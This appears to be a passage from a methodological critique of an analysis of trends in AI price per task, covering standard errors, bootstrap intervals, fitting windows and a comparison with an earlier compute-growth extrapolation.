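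Zhu was right not to claim that the price per task had risen, because the estimate is only one standard error from zero. The interval also includes a substantial fall, so the first version overstates the evidence when it says elsewhere that this price "stopped falling".

The evidence for the gap is also weaker than "established" suggests. The gap is about two standard errors from zero, and its standard error is no smaller than that of the per-task rate. Zhu calculated the interval for the gap in three ways, and two of the three intervals include zero. The third method, a bootstrap that resamples the price listings for both series together, is the best because the other two ignore the errors that the series share.

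Even the bootstrap result is fragile. Zhu ran 4,000 resamples and had to discard about 88 of them (2.2%) because they contained too little data. If the results are normally distributed, about 94 of the remaining resamples would give a gap below zero. An interval based on all 4,000 would include zero if 100 resamples did so, which would require only about six of the discarded ones to fall below zero. Zhu acknowledges that the discarded resamples could matter this much and calls the size of the gap imprecise. Calling the gap itself likely would have been better, especially since the August prices also affect it.

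The November version concludes, more cautiously, that the data don't establish a quality-adjusted fall in the price per task, and every interval it gives for the per-task rates includes zero. That doesn't refute other evidence of falling costs. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They follow the cheapest ways to complete a task, while Zhu's per-task series include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

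### A changed trend and an uncertain sign

OpenAI's compute series gave a precise doubling time. Compute had grown so much that a threefold error in AlphaGo Zero's figure would have left the doubling time between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The extrapolation failed because growth slowed after the window ended. A narrower error range would have made it more convincing but no more accurate. The best warnings of the slowdown were the cost of the hardware and the reasons for the burst of growth in 2016 and 2017, neither of which was part of the series.

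Zhu's rule fixed the window in advance, but 11 monthly changes were too few to determine the sign. The window also depends on the data available, and would be eight months with one more month of per-task data or six without August. Anyone who repeats the analysis as new prices arrive will therefore change the fitting window and the end date together, unless they also report the result with the old window.

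More data would make the estimated trend in per-task price more precise, but only slowly. Zhu calculates an annual rate by adding up the monthly changes and dividing by the time elapsed. If the changes are independent and equally noisy, halving the standard error takes four times as many months of data. Under those assumptions, a rise of 0.47 a year would have to last about 44 months to become just distinguishable from zero.
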